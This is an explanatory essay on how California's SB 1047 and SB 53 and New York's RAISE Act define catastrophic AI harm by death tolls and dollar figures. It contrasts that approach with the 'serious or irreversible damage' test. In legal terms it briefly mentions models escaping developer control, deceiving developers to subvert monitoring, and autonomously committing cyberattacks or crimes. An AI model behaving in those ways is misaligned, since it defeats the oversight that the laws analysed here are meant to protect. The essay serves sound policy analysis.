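# Death-toll and dollar thresholds in frontier AI laws compared with the "serious or irreversible damage" test

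## What are a harm threshold and an irreversibility test?

California and New York have each enacted a law on the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and both laws define the worst harms by numbers of casualties and dollars of damage. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. If an attacker builds a chemical weapon with expert-level help from one of these systems and kills 51 people, the attack meets that threshold. If a thief copies the system's weights, the trained numbers that make it up, anyone with a copy can run the system, and no court or police force can make sure that every copy is gone. But the theft injures nobody on the day it happens, so it does not meet the SB 53 threshold that day.

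SB 53 counts the loss of intangible property, but only when the loss arises from an incident in which the model itself does something on a short list, such as helping to make a weapon or escaping its developer's control. A human thief copying the weights is not on that list, so the loss doesn't count even though the weights are worth a great deal of money.

SB 53 uses a numerical threshold, a legal line defined by a count of deaths, injuries or dollars. Environmental law often uses a different kind of test. *The Paralyzing Principle* (Sunstein, 2002) quotes the best-known version, from the Rio Declaration of 1992, which says that where there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage", governments may not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective protection. The "irreversible" part of that test depends on whether anyone could undo the damage, whatever its size.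 Legislators therefore have to decide whether irreversibility alone should trigger legal duties for AI, even when nobody has died and nobody can yet put a price on the damage.

The AI side of the comparison covers three bills. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024, according to the editor's note on Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024). Wiener then introduced SB 53, which Newsom signed on September 29, 2025. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) describes it as "much narrower than its predecessor" and focused on transparency. In New York, State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores sponsored the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Governor Kathy Hochul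 signed it in December 2025 on terms that substantially rewrote it along the lines of California's law, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). She signed the final version on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

SB 1047 and the RAISE Act as first signed used the term "critical harm", while SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act use "catastrophic risk".

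### Frontier models, weights and open-weight release

SB 53 defines a frontier model as a general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later rounds of training. That is ten times the threshold at which the European Union's AI Act classes a general-purpose model as a systemic risk.

Training adjusts a very large set of numbers, the weights, which determine how the model turns an input into an output. The trained weights are files, and anyone with those files and enough hardware can run the model, train it further for their own purposes, and pass it on. A developer can keep the weights on its own machines and sell access through an interface, or it can publish them in an open-weight release. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a working group wrote at Newsom's request after the veto, gives OpenAI's GPT-4o as an example of a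 closed model and Meta's Llama 3.3 as an example of one with published weights. After an open-weight release, the developer cannot recall the copies on computers it does not control.

Safeguards are easy to remove once a model's files are public. Brookings reported in 2024 that committed individuals could strip the safety training from the openly released frontier models of the time in 45 minutes for less than $2.50.

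SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down in an emergency. The Stanford researcher Fei-Fei Li objected that this would kill open-source AI, because developers cannot control a model once they have released it. The final amendments limited the duty to models and copies that the developer controls. This was sensible drafting, but it meant that the strongest emergency measure in any of the three bills would not have applied to released or stolen copies that the developer could no longer recall.

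### Three jobs of a threshold

A legal threshold is a line that changes what the law requires of someone who crosses it. The Institute for Law & AI, in comments on how to define the regulated models and companies, says the aim is a "clear, measurable, and verifiable bar" that correlates with the risk or benefit at stake. Thresholds in AI law serve at least three purposes, and an argument about one often doesn't apply to the others.

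One use of a threshold is to decide who is regulated, which SB 53 does with computing power and revenue. A company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations is a frontier developer. If it and its affiliates also took in more than $500 million in the previous year, it is a large frontier developer, with heavier duties. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, call computing power a "very imperfect proxy for risk", but they recommend it as a first filter for finding models that deserve a closer look because a company can measure and forecast it early in development.

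A harm threshold can also determine which risks a duty covers. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and its death and dollar thresholds determine which risks the framework must address. No one needs to have died for the duty to apply, because the developer judges whether a possible incident would be large enough to meet the threshold.

The number settles less of that judgement than it seems to. Koessler and colleagues define a risk threshold as a limit on likelihood and severity together, and give an example from American aviation, where the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. SB 53 has a figure for severity and none for likelihood, only the requirement that the risk be "foreseeable and material". Two developers could agree entirely on what fifty-one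 deaths would look like and still disagree about whether a one-in-ten-thousand chance of them is material. (SB 53 leaves a further kind of line, the capability threshold, to the companies: each large developer defines for itself the model abilities that could pose a catastrophic risk.)

Finally, a threshold can serve as a trigger, a condition that starts a legal duty or power once it is met. Under SB 53, a frontier developer that discovers a "critical safety incident" has 15 days to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services. Legislators have some freedom in choosing triggers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* describes reporting systems that define a reportable event by realized harm or by some other unintended outcome, and notes that governments also collect reports of near misses in other fields.

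Bills and laws differ on whether the theft of a model's weights must cause harm before it counts as a reportable incident. In the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), the theft of a covered model's weights was reportable if it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, with no injury required. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the RAISE Act as first signed, had much the same rule. This is a pre-harm trigger, which a dangerous event can meet before anyone knows of any injury or damage. In SB 53 the theft counts only if it "results in death or bodily injury", and the amending bill before the New York State Senate (2026) uses the same words. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the narrowing of some incident categories to those that "actually result in harm" among the changes that answered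 opponents' concerns.

So the threshold of fifty has little to do with whether a company must report a theft. The theft isn't reportable because it hasn't injured anyone yet, but a single injury would be enough. Legislators were evidently willing to act before harm in at least one case, because they kept a trigger that requires no injury. It applies when a model, outside a test, deceives its developer to subvert monitoring in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

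The Institute for Law & AI warns that quantitative thresholds are especially likely to become obsolete and says legislators should make them easy to update. SB 53 provides for this in part. Every year, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer, which concern who is regulated. The department's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page invited public input before June 1, 2026. The department has no such duty to revisit the death and dollar thresholds or the list of reportable incidents.

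### Large, irreversible and non-compensable harm

Sunstein points out in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that any loss is in a sense irreversible, because time runs one way. To separate some harms from others, a law has to define irreversible harm as harm that nobody can undo within a stated time and at a stated cost. A forest that burns down may grow back in 150 years, which makes the damage irreversible on a 30-year horizon and reversible on a 200-year one. An aquifer full of solvent may be cleanable, but only for a sum that no government would ever spend. If a statute omits either figure, the courts have to supply it.

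People often run this together with two neighbouring ideas. Large harm is harm that is big by some count. Non-compensable harm is harm that money cannot make good, whether or not anyone can undo it. Each can occur without the other two:

- A cyberattack scrambles a payment company's records and costs its customers $2 billion. Engineers restore everything from backups within a fortnight, and insurers pay for the interruption. The harm is large, but people have undone it and money has covered it.
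- A removal man drops the last surviving bottle of an old vintage. Nobody can ever make another, but the collector would have sold it at auction anyway and is content with the price. The loss is irreversible, small and compensable.
- A burglar takes the urn that holds a woman's father's ashes. No sum would replace it, but the police find it in a lock-up a week later and bring it back. The loss was non-compensable for as long as it lasted, and then it ended.

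Sunstein's *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* distinguishes an economist's sense of irreversibility, which concerns keeping options open for an uncertain future, from an ethical sense, in which certain losses differ in kind from anything that could be offered in exchange. The economist's sense is close to irreversible harm as defined here, and the ethical sense is closer to non-compensable harm. His *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) treats size separately, setting out one precautionary principle for irreversible harm and another for catastrophic harm, each with its own justification.

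A harm threshold and an irreversibility test overlap when people die, because death is irreversible and money cannot make up for it. A death-toll threshold therefore already covers irreversible harm, provided enough people die. A dollar threshold mostly measures damage that could in principle be repaired or paid for. SB 53 therefore covers some irreversible harm, but it has no way to account for an irreversible event that has not yet hurt anyone.

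Model weights are an awkward case even for the definition just given, because permanently losing control over the copies is not obviously a harm in itself. If a developer publishes the weights of a weak model, the publication is permanent but may never injure anyone. The theft of weights that could help somebody make a pathogen is bad because of what it makes possible. The thief might never use the weights, or might delete them, but others might not know. Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, describes losses as irreparable when nothing can restore the earlier state or when the available remedy is not enough, and adds that outsiders may never know whether it is enough. They may likewise never know whether a thief kept a promise to erase the files. Any legal test that covers stolen weights must either treat a permanent increase in danger as a harm or refer to irreversible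 events instead of harms.

### Disjunctive and conjunctive tests

Whether a test joins its conditions with "or" or "and" matters as much as the conditions themselves. A disjunctive test is met when either of two conditions holds, and a conjunctive test requires both. "Serious or irreversible damage" is disjunctive, so on its face it covers both an enormous but repairable oil spill and a modest but permanent loss. Neither would qualify if the wording were "serious and irreversible damage".

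SB 53 combines the two forms. Its definition of catastrophic risk has roughly this structure:

(more than 50 deaths or serious injuries **or** more than $1 billion in property damage) **and** (help with a weapon of mass destruction **or** an unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime by the model **or** escape from control)

The harm must meet one of the two numbers and also occur by a route within the second bracket. An incident that kills fifty-one people, or many more, by any other route is not a catastrophic risk under the statute.

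Adding "and irreversible" to the first bracket would narrow the law. The $2 billion attack that engineers reversed in a fortnight would no longer qualify, and neither would the stolen weights. Adding "or irreversible" would broaden the law, perhaps without limit, because of Sunstein's point that every loss is irreversible in some sense. The second bracket would still exclude a human thief, so covering the theft would also require changing that list or writing a separate trigger. An intermediate test could require both irreversibility and a seriousness threshold lower than fifty deaths, for example that the developer's own tests had already shown that the model could help someone build a weapon. The theft of such a model's weights would meet that test immediately.

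## How many deaths or dollars count as catastrophic in California and New York?

California and New York now use the same harm threshold, SB 53's 50 casualties or $1 billion, but legislators took about two years to settle on it. SB 1047 had no casualty figure, and its dollar figure was $500 million. In July 2025, SB 53 still set its casualty threshold at more than 100 people, and the RAISE Act that Hochul signed that December set the threshold at 100 people or $1 billion. The wording around the numbers also changed, and some of those changes affect what the laws cover more than the numbers do.

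### "Mass casualties" in SB 1047

SB 1047, as it passed the legislature in August 2024, listed four kinds of critical harm. The first was mass casualties from the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, according to *California’s Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures*, an article from ASIS, an association of security professionals. The second was mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The third was the same level of harm from a model's criminal conduct with limited human oversight. The fourth was other grave harms "of comparable severity".

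The bill didn't define "mass casualties", and the term has no set number in ordinary usage. A federal statute signed in 2013, on federal help with local investigations, defines "mass killings" as three or more killings in a single incident. Emergency planners tend to use "mass casualties" for any event that overwhelms the local hospitals, which could mean a dozen people in a small town and several hundred in Los Angeles. A developer judging whether its model could cause a critical harm would have had to choose a figure without knowing whether the Attorney General would agree.

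The weapons clause also had no dollar threshold as an alternative to casualties. A radiological device that contaminated a port and cost $3 billion to clean up, without seriously hurting anyone, would have fallen under the clause on comparable severity instead.

The first drafts had the opposite gap. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) describes the March 2024 version, which counted mass casualties only for weapons. The draft measured cyberattacks and autonomous crimes only by monetary damage, with a threshold of $500 million. A cyberattack that shut down hospitals, killed 200 patients and cost $50 million would have qualified only under the comparable-severity clause. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a June hearing analysis, shows amendments that added mass casualties to both clauses. The committee explained many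 of its amendments at length, but not this change.

The committee did explain a change to the exemptions. The earlier text covered only harms that would be "significantly more difficult to cause" without the model. The committee said this might exempt an autonomous robot that went on a stabbing spree, because the model's creator could have stabbed people just as easily without it. The amended text instead excluded harm from information that was already public. The committee called this imperfect too, since the public information might have come from another advanced AI.

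The comparable-severity clause was the only provision in the three bills that would have let a court recognize a harm the drafters hadn't listed. This was useful because the list was short and the technology was new, but it left developers unsure what they had to prevent. The clause would also have helped little with irreversible events, such as the theft of model weights that nobody had yet used, because a court would still have had to find a harm as grave as a mass-casualty attack.

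### The parts of SB 53's definition

*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), AGORA's archived copy of the enacted law, defines twelve terms but not "serious injury". The law counts deaths and serious injuries together toward a threshold of more than 50, so 11 deaths and 40 serious injuries would meet it, as would 51 serious injuries and no deaths. The committee's summaries omit the injuries and refer to "more than 50 deaths", which makes the threshold sound much higher than it is.

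The statute counts harm to people and damage to property separately. An incident that kills 45 people and destroys $900 million of property meets neither threshold, so it isn't catastrophic under the statute, although it is plainly worse than one that qualifies by destroying $1.1 billion of property and hurting nobody. A combined total would have avoided this, but legislators would have had to assign an explicit dollar value to a death.

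The harm must also result from the model giving expert-level help with a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or crime without supervision, or escaping control. The only crimes that count are murder, assault, extortion and theft.

The clause on cyberattacks and crimes is much narrower than it was in the summer of 2025. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, it was enough under the July draft for a model to "assist in a cyberattack", and the list of crimes ended with any serious or violent felony. The enacted law omits both. If a criminal gang directs a model at every step of an attack on a water system, the attack has meaningful human oversight and doesn't qualify, whatever the death toll. Arson isn't on the list, so if a model burns down $2 billion of empty warehouses on its own initiative, the fire counts only if the model also evaded someone's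 control or used a cyberattack to start it. Most accidents are also outside the list. For example, if a model runs a chemical plant badly and causes a leak that kills 200 people, its conduct probably wouldn't count as murder.

The clause on escape from control isn't limited to harm that involves a crime or a weapon, so it may turn out to be the broadest of the three. But the law doesn't define evasion, and a developer could reasonably doubt whether a model that ignores one instruction has evaded control.

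SB 53 excludes some harms from its definition of catastrophic risk. Information from a model doesn't count if it is publicly available in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model, meaning a broadly trained general-purpose model. This wording partly addresses the committee's worry in 2024 that one AI system's public output could excuse another's. Lawful activity of the federal government doesn't count either, so a lawful military operation could kill thousands of people with a frontier model's help without being a catastrophic risk. Harm from a model combined with other software is excluded if the model didn't materially contribute to it. Falls in share prices are also excluded.

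### New York's two definitions

The RAISE Act as first signed counted the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion of damages to "rights in money or property". The harm had to come through a weapon of the same four types, or through a model that acted with no meaningful human intervention and did something that would be a crime if a human did it. The crime could be one of intent, recklessness or gross negligence, so the badly run chemical plant might have qualified in New York. If another person inflicted the harm, it counted only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in it and the harm was a foreseeable result that the developer could reasonably have prevented.

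The March 2026 amendments replaced this with SB 53's definition. They widened the law by halving the casualty threshold and adding evasion of control. But they also shortened the list of crimes to match California's, which removed harm from reckless or grossly negligent conduct. News coverage that called the final law weaker was right about much of it, but not about the casualty threshold.

| | SB 1047 as passed, August 2024 (vetoed) | SB 53, draft of July 8, 2025 | RAISE Act as first signed, December 2025 | SB 53 as enacted, and RAISE Act as amended in March 2026 |
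|---|---|---|---|---|
| Term | Critical harm | Catastrophic risk | Critical harm | Catastrophic risk |
| People | "Mass casualties", no number | More than 100 deaths or serious injuries | 100 or more deaths or serious injuries | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries |
| Money | At least $500 million of damage | More than $1 billion, rights in money or property | At least $1 billion, rights in money or property | More than $1 billion, damage to or loss of property |
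| Weapons | Creation or use, with mass casualties | Expert-level help | Creation or use | Expert-level help |
| Model's own conduct | Cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; crimes with limited human oversight | Conducting or assisting a cyberattack; theft, extortion, serious or violent felonies with limited human intervention | Crimes of intent, recklessness or gross negligence with no meaningful human intervention | Cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft with no meaningful human oversight |
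| Evading control | Not listed | Listed | Not listed | Listed |
| Other harms of comparable severity | Yes | No | No | No |
| Can related events count together? | Yes, for a series of cyberattacks | Yes, as a scheme or course of conduct | No rule against it | No, single incident only |
| Implied dollars per person | None, since there is no number | $10 million | $10 million | $20 million |

### How one hundred became fifty

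In early July 2025 the two states' bills had almost the same thresholds, in nearly the same words. New York's RAISE Act, which had just passed both houses, used 100 people and $1 billion. California's SB 53, as amended on July 8, used more than 100 people and more than $1 billion.

Eight days later the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection considered the bill. Its analysis uses the figure of 100 throughout the discussion and says that such a "high threshold" captures "only the most dire situations". The figure of 50 appears near the end, in the amended text. The committee spent pages explaining other amendments, including annual audits and a revenue test that would spare small startups. It listed the change from 100 to 50 among "clarifying, technical, and cleanup amendments" and gave no reason for it there, although the change doubled the weight of each casualty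 relative to the dollar figure.

When the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analyzed SB 53 again in September, it repeated the figure of 50 without explaining it. The committee also wrote that SB 53 and the RAISE Act "similarly define the types of risks", without mentioning that New York's casualty threshold was by then twice California's.

Opponents criticized the definition in July, but none of them proposed a different casualty or dollar figure in the letters that the committee quotes. Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, called the definition "vague and overreaching" and said it left too much to the judgement of whistleblowers and regulators. The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies objected that it covered existing dangers that don't stem from advanced AI, such as ransomware attacks on infrastructure. Supporters didn't defend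 the figures in their letters. Anthropic, which develops frontier models and supported the bill, referred only to "a mass casualty incident or substantial monetary damages".

Most of the later amendments narrowed the bill to meet opponents' concerns. This one widened it but seems to have upset nobody, probably because the difference matters little to a company planning ahead. A released pathogen or a nerve agent in a crowded station that could kill 51 people could usually kill 101, so a developer would have to plan for the same scenarios under either figure. The difference would matter more after a real incident with, say, 70 casualties. This explanation is a guess, since the legislature's analyses don't explain the motives. New York seems to have adopted the figure along with the rest of California's definition when Hochul rewrote the act to follow it.

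### What the numbers imply about a life

If more than 50 casualties and more than $1 billion in property damage are alternative thresholds for the same category of harm, the law implicitly equates one casualty with $20 million of damage. The earlier threshold of 100 casualties implied $10 million. SB 1047 implied no such rate because it didn't specify a number of casualties.

US agencies have a standard figure to compare this with, the value of a statistical life, which is based on what people pay, or accept in wages, for small changes in their risk of dying. If 100,000 people would each pay $137 to remove a one-in-100,000 chance of death, together they would pay $13.7 million to prevent an average of one death. The Department of Transportation used $13.7 million for 2024. The Environmental Protection Agency's long-standing estimate is $7.4 million in 2006 dollars, or about $11.5 million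 at 2024 prices without adjusting for income growth.

At the Department of Transportation's value of a statistical life, $1 billion corresponds to 73 deaths. California's July amendment lowered the death threshold from 100 to 50, which raised the implied value of a death from about three-quarters of the department's figure to about one and a half times that figure. SB 1047's $500 million corresponds to 36 deaths, which is one way a lawyer might have tried to define "mass casualties".

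The comparison looks very different for injuries. The department values a serious injury, the third of six levels on the standard scale, at 10.5 percent of a life, or about $1.4 million. Fifty-one such injuries total roughly $73 million, but SB 53 treats them the same as more than $1 billion of property damage. A court might read "serious injury" more strictly than the transport scale does, which would narrow the gap. Even so, the law gives far more weight to injuries than to property damage, and most readers would probably agree with that.

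These rates shouldn't be read as a policy, because the value of a statistical life is based on small reductions in risk spread over many people, while a threshold only determines which incidents count. The legislature also kept the dollar figure at $1 billion when it halved the number of people, so it probably didn't calculate one number from the other. Fifty people and $1 billion seem to have been chosen as round numbers that felt large enough.

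Inflation will also lower the real value of SB 53's dollar threshold without any vote by legislators, because the law's definition has no inflation adjustment. The June 2024 text of SB 1047 adjusted its dollar amounts every year. If inflation runs at 3 percent a year, $1 billion in ten years will buy what $744 million buys today, and the implied rate will fall from $20 million to about $15 million a person in today's money.

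American law also uses lower thresholds. Under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rules, an accident can become an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence" based partly on whether it causes five deaths or hospitalizations off-site within 30 days, or $5 million of off-site damage. Companies can then lose some of their defences when victims sue. Like SB 53, the nuclear rule sets alternative thresholds for people and dollars and counts the dead and the badly hurt together, but it requires a tenth as many people. Its thresholds imply only $1 million a person because the dollar figure is decades old, and such rules can evidently go a long time without an update.

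### What counts as property

The property threshold in SB 53 covers "damage to, or loss of, property", tangible or intangible. The July draft referred to damage to "rights in money or property", but the committee's amendments removed the reference to money. One passage of the September analysis still uses the old phrase, so it is unclear how much the drafters meant by the change.

Whether lost revenue counts as property loss could decide if a cyberattack meets the threshold, because lost trade is often the largest cost. Suppose a model, acting on its own, disables an airline's booking system for two weeks. Ruined servers and deleted records are damaged property, and stolen funds are lost property. The fall in the airline's share price doesn't count, because the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reports an amendment that excludes lost equity value. Without that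 exclusion, almost any embarrassing incident at a large listed company could reach $1 billion in an afternoon. The revenue from passengers who flew with other airlines is less clear. Lawyers often separate damage to property from purely economic loss, and a court could hold that expected sales were never the airline's property. It could also treat a signed contract as intangible property and count its loss. The $2 billion attack on a payment company, described earlier, would be a hard case if most of the $2 billion was lost business.

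SB 53 also doesn't specify how to value the losses it counts. For example, a destroyed factory's market price and replacement cost may differ by hundreds of millions of dollars.

The thresholds mostly leave out damage to wild nature. A toxin that kills a salmon farmer's stock destroys property with a price, but if it kills every wild salmon in a river, it destroys something no private person owns. California might argue that the state holds wildlife on behalf of the public and can claim for its loss, but someone would still have to value that loss at more than $1 billion. The extinction of a small fish with no commercial value would be valued at little or nothing, even though it is irreversible. Environmental law developed its "serious or irreversible" wording for losses of this kind, but neither of SB 53's thresholds covers them unless people also die or owners also lose money.

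### What "single incident" leaves out

The deaths or the dollars must arise from a single incident. The July draft covered a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies called this contradictory, because it listed a single incident alongside much longer patterns of behaviour, and said it was "vastly expanding the scope of the bill". The enacted law kept only the single incident. The committee's September list of changes mentions narrower definitions in general but not this change, which the business groups had asked for. Other drafts also went beyond a single incident. The June 2024 text of SB 1047 counted cyberattack damage from "multiple related incidents", and the first RAISE Act had no single-incident requirement.

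The limit matters most for harm made up of many smaller harms. A model that escapes its developer's control and steals $100,000 from each of 20,000 businesses over a year has taken $2 billion. If each theft is an incident, none of them comes near the threshold. If the escape is the incident and the thefts are its results, the total is twice the $1 billion threshold. SB 53 doesn't define "incident", so either reading is possible. A developer has a good argument for the first one, because the legislature removed the phrase "scheme, or course of conduct", which covered the whole year of thefts.

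Weapons raise the same difficulty. An extremist could use a model's expert help to make a nerve agent, then kill ten people in each of six cities over several months. Those 60 deaths look like the result of six incidents, each below the threshold, whereas 60 deaths from a single release would meet it. A prosecutor could answer that the model helped him only once, when he made the agent, and that all 60 deaths arose from that help.

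However, the word "single" limits how many events may cause the harm, not how long the consequences may take. One release of an engineered virus is one incident even if the resulting deaths occur over three years and on five continents. A series of small thefts fits the requirement less well, even if they happen quickly.

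## What duties depend on these definitions?

SB 1047 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and the RAISE Act as Hochul first signed it contained much the same ban. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act, the two laws now on the books, have more precise definitions than SB 1047 but impose much lighter duties. A large developer whose model poses a catastrophic risk must describe how it assesses and manages the risk, but may release the model anyway.

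### What SB 1047 would have banned

SB 1047 covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing to train, along with some costly modified versions. Before training, a developer had to protect the model against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down promptly, and write a safety protocol with tests for an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Before releasing the model, or using it for anything much beyond training and evaluation, the developer had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a critical harm, keep records that would let outsiders repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to add safeguards. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not release or use the model.

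The developer would have made the judgement itself, without an agency approving releases in advance, and the Attorney General could have challenged it in court. Reasonable care is the ordinary standard of negligence law. The bill listed factors for a court to consider, such as whether the company had followed its protocol and how that protocol compared with those of companies with similarly powerful models. None of these factors would have been conclusive, but a careless company might have benefited from the comparison if its rivals were equally careless.

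From 2026, an independent auditor would have examined each developer every year, and its chief technology officer or someone more senior would have signed an annual statement on the critical harms the model might cause. Companies that rent out computing power would have had to identify any customer buying enough to train a covered model and be able to cut that customer off.

The Attorney General could have sought a fine of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30 percent for later violations. On a $1 billion training run, those limits would be $100 million and $300 million. A violation could draw a fine without a critical harm if it caused a single death or injury, damaged or lost someone's property, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. So if poor security had let thieves copy a dangerous model, the developer might have faced a fine before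 anyone used the copy, provided the Attorney General persuaded a court that the threat was imminent.

The Attorney General could also have sought an injunction, but for an open-weight release this would usually have come too late, because nobody can recall the copies. For these releases, the ban would have worked mainly through deterrence, so the size of the possible fine would have mattered a good deal.

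### New York's ban and its repeal

AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) gives the text that Hochul signed in December 2025. The act applied to companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models. They had to implement safeguards against an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and they could not deploy a model if doing so would create such a risk. "Deploy" included the company's own use of the model, except for purposes such as training and testing.

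The maximum fines were $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and the Attorney General didn't have to show that anyone had suffered harm or faced an imminent threat. In that respect New York's ban was easier to enforce than California's would have been, but it was weaker in other ways, since the signed text had no shutdown requirement and no audits. An earlier Senate print had included annual independent audits and protection for employees who reported dangers, but neither was in the bill that reached Hochul.

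The amending law replaced the whole article. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1428* (2026), the new article forbids a large frontier developer to develop, deploy or operate frontier models in New York unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid its share of the fees. The statement gives details such as the company's names, addresses and, if it is privately held, major owners. This ban applies whether or not a model poses a catastrophic risk, so a company that has filed and paid can release a model that does.

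### What SB 53 makes companies write

The death-toll and dollar thresholds in SB 53 mainly determine what large frontier developers must cover in their published frameworks. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) lists ten topics for a framework, including the developer's own capability thresholds, use of outside assessors, protection of unreleased weights and handling of risks from internal use of its models. When the developer releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments. It must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule.

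The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection acknowledges in *SB 53* (2025) that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures". But the company must comply with whatever it has written, and the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

Suppose a company's tests indicate that its new model could guide a chemistry student through making a nerve agent. If the company has promised in its framework to withhold such a model, releasing it violates SB 53. If the company has promised only that senior staff will review the test results, it can release the model after that review without violating SB 53. Companies therefore have a reason to promise little. They also have some reason not to look careless, because customers, journalists and their own staff can read the framework, and they must publish a justification for any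 material change within 30 days. It is hard to know how strong this pressure is.

As part of the case for disclosure, the committee recalls the working group's comparison with the tobacco industry, which concealed its knowledge that smoking causes lung cancer. If tobacco companies had been required to publish their findings, governments could have acted sooner. This is a good argument for making companies publish, but it was other laws that restricted tobacco, and SB 53 gives a government that reads an alarming framework no power to stop a model's release.

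SB 53's prohibitions concern speech and employment. Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. They also may not retaliate against certain employees who report dangers to the Attorney General, federal authorities or particular people inside the company. If such an employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, for example, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

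The casualty threshold limits which warnings SB 53's whistleblower protection covers, because a report must concern a "specific and substantial danger" resulting from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53. If the company has violated nothing, an engineer who warns the Attorney General that a model could help kill thirty people would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law instead. SB 53 protects only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, and the legislature removed contractors from the protection.

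The same round of amendments dropped the independent audits that were due to start in 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. For a company with $500 million in revenue, the smallest that counts as a large frontier developer, $1 million is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. For the biggest companies the penalty is negligible, unless the Attorney General can show many separate violations. Smaller frontier developers must report incidents too, but the penalty clause doesn't apply to them.

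### SB 53's four kinds of critical safety incident

Of the four kinds of critical safety incident that developers have 15 days to report, the casualty and dollar thresholds affect only two:

- Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or copies them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and harm results. The numerical threshold applies here directly.
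- A developer loses control of a frontier model and this causes death or bodily injury. A single injury is enough here, as it is for theft, although the statute doesn't define loss of control.
- A model deceives its developer, outside a test, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Nobody need be hurt, and the thresholds come in as a forecast of what the model might do.

This leaves a gap for attacks that kill 50 or fewer people. If a customer uses a model's expert help to make a nerve agent and kills 12 people with it, nobody has stolen weights, lost control of the model or been deceived by it, so the attack is reportable only if a catastrophic risk has materialized. On the natural reading none has, because the casualties are too few. A regulator could reply that the risk was of a much larger attack and that the 12 deaths mean it has partly materialized, but a company's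 lawyers would probably prefer the first reading.

The committee seems to have thought that the reporting rules covered more than this. It lists detecting that a model "helped develop a bioweapon" as an example of an incident that a developer must report immediately to law enforcement. Under the enacted text, a developer has 24 hours to alert the authorities when a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. A finished bioweapon that a criminal hasn't yet used has injured nobody and fits none of the four kinds of critical safety incident, however imminent the danger. The 24-hour rule would apply if the weapon had already caused a catastrophe and threatened more deaths, or if a model's deception put lives at immediate risk. A sensible developer would still tell the police about an unused weapon, but SB 53 doesn't require it to.

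The committee says the reporting system is meant to catch potential harms "before escalating into catastrophes". That is hard to reconcile with the concession to opponents that made some kinds of incident reportable only after actual harm. A report made after someone has been injured can help prevent another attack, but it comes too late to prevent the first.

The delay could be long when someone steals weights. If thieves copy a model in March and use the copy to poison someone in November, the theft becomes reportable only after the poisoning, and the 15 days begin when the developer discovers the connection. The developer might never discover it, because thieves are unlikely to announce which model they used and the developer can't monitor a copy running on someone else's machines.

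### The whistleblower chapter's wider definition

SB 53 defines a critical safety incident a second time, in the Labor Code. Section 1107, as FindLaw reproduces it, includes unauthorized access to weights that results in "death, bodily injury, or damage to, or loss of, property". It also refers to foundation models in general, whereas the reporting rules are limited to frontier models. Someone who read only this section might conclude that a theft of weights that caused only financial loss is reportable.

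The Labor Code definition helps determine which employees are protected, because protection covers those responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents, as that section defines such incidents. Under its wider wording, a security engineer who guards a model against theft has a better claim to protection, even though the most likely damage from theft would be financial. The wider wording doesn't expand what the developer must report or what the employee may safely speak about.

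It is also unclear whether stealing weights is itself a loss of property. A thief who copies a file leaves the developer with the original. The developer has lost secrecy and perhaps much of the file's commercial value, and a court might count that as a loss of property. But the definition covers access or copying that "results in" a loss, which suggests that the copying must have some further consequence.

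### What the older lists covered

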